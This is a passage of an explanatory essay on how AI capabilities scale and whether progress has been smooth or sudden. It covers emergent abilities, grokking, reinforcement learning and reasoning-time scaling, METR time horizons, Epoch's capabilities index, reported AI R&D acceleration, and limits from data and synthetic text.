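Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained each size of network hundreds of times from different random starting points. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. As the networks got larger, the chance of being in the successful cluster rose gradually.

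Luck in training can produce a jump in ability even if there is no particular size at which the jump must happen. Suppose failed networks score 0% and successful ones score 90%. If the chance of success rises from 40% to 60% as networks get larger, the average score rises from 36% to 54%, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 90%. Researchers usually train only one network of each size, so they may see a jump or a smooth rise depending on luck.

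Zhao and colleagues still found the clusters when they scored each answer on a continuous measure, the highest loss on any of its tokens. They also found one abrupt effect of size. Networks with a single layer never solved the longer sums, however wide they were, while deeper networks could. But this minimum size was well below the size at which most networks succeeded.

They found similar clusters in a language model with half a billion parameters, after resetting its last layers and training it further on news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the training data, some of the model's 80 copies learned to give a valid answer and others didn't. A model three times as large always learned to. Part of the apparent leap in scores on multiple-choice tests may therefore come from learning to answer with A, B, C or D. Nobody has trained a leading model dozens of times to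 see how much its abilities depend on luck, because it would cost far too much.

Some changes during training are also sudden. If a story mentions "Mrs Dalgleish" and "Mrs" appears again a page later, a good guess for the next word is "Dalgleish", even if the name never occurred in the training data. Transformers make this guess with induction heads, which need two attention steps. First, a head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came just before it. The induction head then searches for a position whose preceding token matches the current one, and raises the probability of the token it finds there.

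Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied these heads in 34 transformers in 2022. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), all those with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Olsson's team measured how much lower the loss was late in a text than near its start, which shows how well the network uses context. The difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 as the induction heads formed. The loss itself changed, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have caused the rise.

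The jump came after about the same amount of training in networks of very different sizes. In other cases, a jump during training can look like a jump with size. The same review describes abilities that stay at chance until the overall loss falls below some threshold. If a task needed a loss of 2.0, then in the table of Chinchilla losses above, the model with 10 billion parameters would fail and the one with 100 billion would succeed.

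Grokking is a dramatic example of sudden improvement during training. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI named it in 2022, after training small networks on tables of arithmetic with some entries left out. The networks soon got every training example right, but still did badly on the missing entries. After far more training, they suddenly got those right too.

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what had happened in one such network, which had learned to add numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113. This is like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network treated the numbers as angles and added them with trigonometry. This method had been developing gradually for a long time before the network's performance on new sums jumped. At first the network relied mostly on memorised answers. The jump came when training, which penalised large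 weights, removed these answers.

So a jump can be a real change in what a network can do and still have gradual causes that researchers could detect beforehand. But they would have to know what to measure, and Nanda's team worked that out only by analyzing a network that had already learned the task. Grokking also depends on repeating a small set of examples thousands of times, so it may not be how a language model acquires most of its abilities.

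### From loss to test scores

Developers would like a formula that converts loss into scores on particular tests. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a simple, predictable relationship in 18 of them, or 39%. On each of the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, alternately rose and fell, showed no trend, were too noisy to use, or jumped.

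Small differences in experimental setup had large effects on the results. Scores on a test of common sense went up and down in one study but rose steadily in another that used the same training text and differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On a different test, which of two training corpora gave better results depended on the text the researchers used to measure the loss.

The 39% is a low estimate of how much is predictable, because it counts only one kind of curve. Scores that follow a clean S-shape are grouped with the jumps, even though S-shapes aren't arbitrary, just hard to extrapolate from the early part alone. Abilities also grow more regularly when the training data stay the same. The 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues draws on evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. This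 doesn't hold when the data differ, and *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that models trained with equal computation can then get quite different scores.

As the earlier example of commas and deductions showed, the average loss over all tokens is a crude summary. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead trains a network to forecast test scores from the losses on individual tokens, so the forecast could reflect progress on the rare tokens that matter.

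Average scores over many tests rise more smoothly with network size than scores on single tests. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that size predicts benchmark scores so strongly that a standard statistical method for identifying separate abilities mostly recovered the number of parameters. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that a larger model will be better overall, but much less confident that it will be better at any particular task.

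However, models don't always become more like people as they improve. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared models with people who completed sentences such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". Larger models ranked the possible words more as people did, but when three quarters of people chose the same word, the best model typically gave it a probability of only about 25%. In earlier research, by contrast, smaller models better predicted how long people take to read each word.

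### Scaling reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used over 400,000 hours of GPU time, mostly on maths problems, and found that the success rate follows the same log-sigmoid as the agents in *EdgeBench*:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^b)

Here C, the computation used for reinforcement learning, replaces time, and R₀ is the success rate at the start. As before, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid the halfway point and b the steepness. If b is 2, which is close to one measured value, the model has made 80% of its gain at twice C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid. This levels off much faster than ordinary training does. Near the ceiling, ten times as much computation would divide the remaining shortfall by about 100, whereas in the Chinchilla formula it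 divides the excess loss by about 1.5.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run correctly predicted performance over the next 50,000, on new problems of the same kind. But the ceiling on performance applies only to one model and one method. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger model had a higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the computation. Some methods that looked best early on had lower ceilings than others.

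Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) reported a different shape for its own model, a straight line against the logarithm of the number of training steps. The two shapes may not conflict, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of two training runs and could often hardly tell them apart. When they continued to step 350, the run with only maths problems stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with maths and code bent towards a ceiling. Forecasts were good for maths and worse for coding and planning. A straight line in a company's chart is therefore little evidence that the ceiling is far away.

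The gains from reinforcement learning also depend on earlier training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained networks of up to a billion parameters on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The loss on the games predicted how well a network would solve puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added a fixed amount to the puzzle score, and this amount was larger for networks trained on more games. A similar pattern appeared in a language model trained on mathematical text.

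Reinforcement learning may only make existing skills more reliable, in which case what it can achieve is limited by what the model has already learned from text. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) sets out the main evidence for this view. A model usually does better on its first attempt after reinforcement learning, but the original model often catches up when both get many attempts.

The evidence is mixed. On one type of planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. They also found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was absent from 16 attempts by the original. Some of these strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the original model uses 1% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts 85% of the time. In the chess experiments, training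 led the model to play correct moves in hard puzzles that it had almost never played before, but it also reinforced some wrong moves.

The difference between gaining a new ability and becoming more reliable at an old one may not matter much to a user. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts seems unable to solve it. If more training raises its success rate to one in two, it seems to have gained a new ability, even if only the odds changed.

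### Scaling reasoning time

A developer can also use more computation on each answer without changing the weights. In September 2024, OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, with a chart of its scores on AIME, a maths competition for school students. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation used to answer.

A simple example shows how such a line can arise. Suppose a model solves three problems in 10%, 1% and 0.1% of attempts, and a checker recognises right answers. With 10 attempts at each, the model solves 0.8 of the problems on average. With 100 it solves 1.7, and with 1,000 it solves 2.6. Each of these tenfold increases adds nearly one problem, because it makes the model likely to solve the next hardest one. Going to 10,000 attempts adds only 0.4, because no harder problems remain that the model can solve. The line continues only while there are harder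 problems that the model can sometimes solve.

Writing one long answer, as distinct from making many short attempts, can also raise a model's performance ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues let their model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, it learned more slowly at first but ended up with a higher ceiling.

Longer reasoning isn't always better reasoning, though. During Muse Spark's training, Meta rewarded correct answers but penalised long ones. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by writing more. Then, in what Meta calls a "phase transition", it began solving the problems with far fewer tokens. After that its answers grew longer again, and its scores rose further.

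## Has AI progress over time been smooth, or has it come in jumps?

Scaling laws don't predict when companies will spend more or find better methods, and either could happen in bursts. So progress could come in jumps over time even if every scaling law held exactly.

### Measuring a jump in years

The research group AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how long earlier progress would have taken to get equally far:

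size of jump = (new record − record expected from the trend) / (yearly progress before the jump)

ImageNet gives a simple example. The winning programs got 28.2% of the pictures wrong in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. At that rate, the error in 2012 would have been 23.4%. AlexNet's was 15.3%, which is 8.1 points better, so it delivered 3.4 years of progress at once. (Two earlier results are a very thin basis for a trend.)

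*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a search through 37 technological trends, which found ten events that each clearly produced more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) also counts 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The group was looking for jumps, so these numbers don't show how common jumps are in technology generally.

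A jump measured in years of progress at the previous rate looks smaller when progress was already fast. According to AI Impacts (2015), the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, averaged 106 knots, a jump equal to 351 years of progress by ship. The R-7 missile of 1957 could travel at about 10,000 knots, but its jump equalled only about 500 years because aircraft had made the trend much steeper by then. AI has improved quickly for over a decade, so even a dramatic advance may equal only a few months of progress.

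### Did the transformer break a trend?

In 2021, the AI risk researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether AI would approach human ability gradually. One of their test cases was the transformer, which Yudkowsky saw as the sort of single insight that changes what is possible. Christiano looked for its effect on text prediction and couldn't find one. Predictions on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, had improved fairly steadily since at least 2014, and they kept improving at about the same rate in late 2017 and 2018, when the first transformers came out. Christiano allowed that progress might have been slower before 2013, a period for which there are few records.

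Yudkowsky replied that nobody knew how to predict the abilities people care about from these smooth lines. The previous section gives this some support, since an ability can emerge abruptly as models get larger while the average loss hardly changes.

Christiano seems to be right about the Penn Treebank benchmark, but with only about a million words of training text, it was a poor test of the transformer's main advantage. Transformers can learn from every position in a text at once, which matters much more when training on billions of words. The design made GPT-3 practical three years later, and by then researchers had made so many other improvements that it is hard to say what the trend would have been without the transformer.

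A more general argument for expecting smooth progress is that when many people are trying to improve something, they have usually found the easy gains already, and a new approach tends to start out worse than the old one. Big jumps are then more likely in neglected areas. When printing arrived, for example, Europe was producing only about 50,000 manuscripts a year, with the labour of perhaps 25,000 people. A counterargument is that an approach that starts out worse also attracts little money, so progress speeds up once it overtakes the old one and people switch to it, as happened when cars replaced horses. Reasoning models may be another example.

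### Epoch's index and the speed-up of 2024

Single benchmarks are a bad guide to long-run progress because models soon reach the top of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines dozens of benchmarks into one number per model, using a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty b and a slope a. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

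A model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73% if the slope is 1 and 88% if the slope is 2. A program finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores together, so researchers can compare models that have no benchmarks in common. The scale is set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and stayed at the top of this index for about a year. Progress then sped up, though at the time that year could easily have looked like the start of a stall.

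Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful study of that speed-up. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons (explained below), an index built from several maths benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, with t as time in years.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
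|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One pace for reasoning models, another for the rest, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise linear | One line, possibly with a break | Constant, or changing once |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rising slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rising by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rising |
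| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rising by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at the date t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI tested each curve on later models. For the ECI, it fitted the curves to data up to June 2024 and measured how far off their predictions were over the following six months. Then it added one more model to the data and repeated the process. It also prepared the data in four ways, because a company that splits one advance into five releases can make progress look faster. The main conclusions held for all four.

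Progress clearly sped up on three of the measures. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit those three best overall. In that fit, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the other models had. Several of the accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

The researchers labelled the models after the event, which gave the split an advantage over real forecasts. Nobody in June 2024 could have used the split to foresee the jump. The label also covers more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer, and written reasoning, which all came within a few months of each other, so the data can't show which mattered most.

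WeirdML was the exception, in that a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers had been training for. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change.

All three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics. Developers have worked hardest on these fields, which suit reinforcement learning. The proofs of famous conjectures described earlier also come from these fields. The study is good evidence that progress sped up there, but weak evidence about writing, management or scientific judgment.

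### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures progress in a more intuitive unit. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a curve to each agent's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the agent's time horizon. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, and an agent usually finishes them much sooner than a person would. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, but the tasks must be much shorter if it has to succeed more reliably. With a β of 0.56, the same curve gives it an 80% chance on tasks of one hour.

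In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR reported a time horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. Doubling every seven months is 3.3-fold growth per year, and doubling every four months is eightfold. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the figures METR revised in January 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

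By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Its January revision had raised the number of tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Weeks later METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a time horizon of about five hours, so the range allows anything from almost no progress to nearly four doublings. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

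The newest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

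METR's estimate of the growth rate is more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. If METR overestimated all the human times by half, every horizon would be too long by half, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to better programmers, but this bias remains untested.

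A tenfold increase in time horizon may also be harder at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed most of that easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, which could explain part of the apparent acceleration, but not the growth since then. From o3 in April 2025 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon rose from 110 minutes to about 12 hours, doubling about every three and a half months.

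The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. The people doing them know little about the project beforehand, so METR compares them to new hires, who are slower than experienced employees. In other fields, METR found similar growth but very different horizons. METR's *Notes* also reports that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests on a popular benchmark.

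Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with data on research tasks inside two companies. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. This is a strong argument against assuming that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do a day and a half of ordinary work. It is weaker evidence that METR's own measurements are wrong, because Naam compares company data with an extrapolation, and the tasks are different.

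### The leap in coding agents

Many programmers experienced late 2025 as a jump. Models released around then, especially Claude Opus 4.5 in November, led some to stop writing code by hand and start supervising agents. But Opus 4.5 is close to the existing trend on METR's chart.

A steady improvement can cause a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose a job takes a programmer 60 minutes, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes 40. If the agent fails, the programmer has to do the job anyway. With a success rate of p, delegating takes

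40 + (1 − p) × 60 minutes

on average, which is less than 60 only when p is above two thirds. An agent that improves from 60% to 70% goes from wasting the programmer's time to saving it. If many jobs are close to this threshold, a lot of people will change how they work within a few months.

Better software around the models, and people's growing familiarity with them, probably helped too. An earlier model might have been good enough if people had known how to use it. So the way people programmed changed abruptly, but this doesn't show that the models' abilities jumped.

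### The jump at Mythos, and what followed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. On the company's own version of the capabilities index, the score rose from about 153 to about 161. The earlier trend was just under 16 points a year, so the index rose in two months by as much as it had previously risen in six. Soon afterwards, Todd considered four explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* First, the result could be a fluke, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Second, it could come from an unusually large increase in training computation, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use and was probably a much bigger model. Third, agents might have learned general planning skills that make ever longer tasks possible. Fourth, AI might already be speeding up Anthropic's research. Todd found the first two most plausible.

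By AI Impacts' measure, the jump was very small. The trend would have added 2.6 points in those two months, and the other 5.4 equal about four months of progress at the trend's rate. A ten-year jump, which is about the smallest that AI Impacts lists for crossing the Atlantic, would require more than 150 points, nearly eight times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Later models help to separate Todd's explanations. If the jump was a fluke or came from a one-off increase in computation, new models should stay about five points above the old trend. If the pace has changed, the gap should widen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone can be read as a single step at Mythos, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump followed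 by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. With that slope, the gap would grow from about 5 points to about 10 within six months. The best description so far is therefore a jump followed by a faster trend, similar to Epoch AI's account of 2024, though it depends on a handful of models.

### Steady at Google, faster at Anthropic

Two reports from October and November 2026 reached opposite conclusions about the pace of AI research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

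The other is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main numbers. Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised METR. The estimate from Anthropic's index was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

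Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors were more important in late 2025.

That is a large effect, because for AI alone to make progress 1.8 times as fast, it would have to make researchers over four times as productive. This follows from a rough rule that the pace of progress grows as the 0.4th power of researchers' productivity. The pace grows more slowly than productivity because researchers also need computation, which AI assistance doesn't supply. The rule matches Todd's estimates that researchers who are 1.6 times as productive make progress 1.2 times as fast, and that a fourfold gain in productivity less than doubles the pace. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity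 gain from Mythos in an informal survey, but Todd and others thought the true figure was much lower, partly because programmers have overestimated such gains before.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Google's report is a self-assessment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

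Both reports could still be right. Anthropic may use AI more effectively in its research, or it may have started further behind. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

### A ruler with no natural unit

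Nearly all these findings compare one stretch of progress with another, which assumes, without good reason, that a point on the index always stands for the same amount of ability. Physics explains why a rise from 20°C to 30°C is the same increase in temperature as one from 30°C to 40°C, but no theory of intelligence explains why a rise from 130 to 140 on the ECI would be the same increase in ability as one from 140 to 150. The size of a point depends on the S-shaped formula that turns scores into abilities, and other formulas fit the scores about as well. The index can rank models fairly reliably, but a bend in its trend may come from how the index is scaled.

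This could happen if the program underestimates a new benchmark's slope, which is how steeply its score rises with ability. If the true slope is 1.5 and the fitted slope is 1, a one-unit rise in a model's ability raises the index by 1.5, and steady progress looks 50% faster. Around 2024, researchers introduced many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, with fitted slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. When the fit leaves out a penalty that pulls the slopes together, the ratio is about 2. If the true ratio is 2 and the fit allows for only 1.5, the index would exaggerate recent progress by a third, which is too little to explain a pace two or three times as fast. But the new benchmarks also test what reasoning models are best at, and nobody knows how much that adds to the exaggeration.

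METR's chart also combines different kinds of tasks. Its shortest tasks are single steps in software work, and most of the others are longer jobs that need many steps to go right. A slight gain in reliability per step has a much larger effect on a long job than on a single step. The trend bends upwards at about the point where models could already do the short tasks and further gains came from the long ones. The agreement between METR's horizons and the ECI is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, because both may have the same flaw. WeirdML is a single benchmark and shows no bend, as this objection would predict, but Epoch AI's explanation for that result fits equally well.

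Measuring ability in hours doesn't solve the problem, even though hours are a natural unit of time. METR puts the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 at 293 and 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the ten weeks between the two releases would have brought more progress than all of AI's earlier history. Taking the logarithm avoids this absurd result and turns exponential growth into a straight line. We can't tell from either the linear or the logarithmic chart whether AI's underlying ability is improving exponentially.

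The objection is weaker against the difference between companies, because a distorted index would affect every developer's models. Distortion alone can't explain why the speed-up looks larger at Anthropic than across all developers, unless the newer benchmarks happen to favour Anthropic's strengths.

Todd prefers revenue, which is harder to game. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But total revenue can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. Suppose one company earns 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns 1 and grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up a larger share of it each year.

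In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at a rate that would multiply it by 81 in a year. Todd doubted this could last, because there weren't enough chips. He asked whether growth would settle near the company's usual tenfold a year or fall to OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Revenue also depends on prices and on how quickly customers change their habits, so its growth can slow while the models keep improving at the same rate.

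## Which shortages could stall progress, and how would a stall unfold?

Because there weren't enough chips, Todd doubted that Anthropic's revenue could keep growing as it did in early 2026. Text, electricity, money and suitable training tasks could run short too. Most of these shortages would slow progress without stopping it.

Suppose that each tenfold increase in computation buys a similar gain in ability. The time between gains then depends only on how fast computation grows:

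years per gain = log 10 / log(yearly growth)

| Yearly growth in computation | Years per gain |
|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.4 |
| 4-fold | 1.7 |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 |

The times are illustrative, because nobody has shown that tenfold increases bring equal gains (each reduces loss by less than the one before). The growth rates are close to real ones. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The computing power a dollar buys grows by 49% a year, so purchases of computing power would grow about 1.5-fold a year if spending stayed flat.

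Growth in the total stock of chips would take longer to slow. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so that year's purchases made up about two thirds of the chips installed by the end of it. If spending had then stopped growing, the stock would still have doubled in the next year and grown 1.7-fold in the year after, with annual growth then settling towards 1.5-fold. Even if spending had halved and stayed there, the stock would have grown about 1.5-fold a year, ignoring chips that wear out.

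Training compute has grown partly because training runs have become longer, and that source of growth is running out anyway. Epoch AI finds that runs have become 1.4 times as long each year, but that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a company could start later with better chips and overtake them. If the trend continues, the longest runs will reach nine months around 2027. Without longer runs, compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers made up the difference by using more chips at once.

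### Human-written text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of usable public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and the benefit of training on the same text more than once. That is nine times as much text as DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on. The paper projects that language models will use up this stock between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if developers train small models on unusually large amounts of text.

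A rough calculation gives a similar date. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run would need the whole stock two and a half years later, around the start of 2028. Epoch AI's estimate of the stock is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens. But the computation needed grows with the square of the data, so even a stock ten times as large would last less than three years longer.

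People aren't writing fast enough to meet the demand for training text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the computation used to train on it grows fourfold. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, cites an estimate that AI rather than people has produced more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. Some companies now pay for private collections, as Amazon did when it licensed the New York Times's articles in May 2025.

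Training can continue after the text runs out, but with smaller gains. In the earlier table of Chinchilla losses, a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens had 0.060 of avoidable loss left, and 0.028 of that came from limited data. With no more text, larger networks could remove at most the other 0.032.

Developers can also train a model on the same text several times. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that up to four passes are almost as good as new text, after which the gains shrink quickly. Kim and colleagues limited their networks to 200 million tokens and found that too many passes made predictions on new text worse, because the networks overfitted. Two changes helped a lot. They used weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero, at up to 30 times the usual strength, and they averaged the predictions of several separately trained networks.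 With unlimited computation, the best combination should reach a loss that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match. A single small network could then learn most of the benefit from the group, so the finished model needn't take much computation to run.

If that saving held for the largest models, it would postpone the shortage by about two years. Kim and colleagues expect the saving to last as the amount of text grows, but DeepSeek's training set is 165,000 times as large as the one in their main experiments.

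### Synthetic text and model collapse

Models can also write training text. The best-known danger is model collapse, in which each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output and reflects the original data less accurately than the last.

When models learn from text written by earlier models, rare topics tend to disappear first. Suppose one document in 1,000 is about bell-ringing, and each model learns only from 1,000 documents written by the model before it. Even if the probability that a model writes about each topic exactly matches that topic's share of its training documents, there is a 37% chance that the first batch contains nothing about bell-ringing, in which case no later model can learn about it. The chance that the topic has disappeared rises to about 73% after five generations.

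Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues showed a decline of this kind in a 125-million-parameter language model in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained each generation of the model on the previous generation's versions of a set of Wikipedia articles. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 20 to 28. The damage was minor when they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round.

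*Position* (2026) notes that the most catastrophic collapses often come from experiments that throw away the human text, which developers have no reason to do. Subtler distortions can remain even when the human text is kept. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) reports that, in tests with a GPT-2 model, adding synthetic documents to all the earlier data neither improved the model nor made it much worse. The model did improve when three quarters of the added documents were fresh human text.

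*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical result that sounds much worse: as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. The two findings may be compatible, since a model could stop improving with only a small error left. For example, if one blood-pressure reading in ten comes from a faulty cuff that adds 10 points, the average is 1 point too high, however many readings we collect. If the faulty cuff supplies one reading in a thousand, more readings still can't remove the error, but it is only 0.01 points. In practice, the size of the remaining error matters most, and it depends on the quality of the synthetic text as well as its share of the data.

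The most encouraging evidence comes from training on rewritten text. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained models partly on web documents that a small model had rewritten as tutorials, tables, question-and-answer lists or mathematical explanations. They counted the computation used for rewriting as part of the training total. The best share of rewritten text rose from under 10% in the smallest runs to 32% in the largest. With that mixture, the trained model predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, using about a tenth of the computation. On average it did slightly worse, largely because the rewriter had seen much more code.

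They also tried a harder case with only 5 billion tokens of human text. The rewriter was the same size as the final model and was trained on those same tokens, so its rewrites couldn't add outside knowledge. Repeating the original text stopped helping after three passes, but adding rewrites gave a better model at every budget. Presumably the rewrites present the same facts in forms that are easier to learn from.

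This goes beyond the AI Index, which in April found no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of human text in the first stage of training. But the largest training run by Roberts and colleagues used only about one fifty-thousandth as much computation as Grok 4's, and every rewrite still started from a human document.

### Chips and the machines that make them

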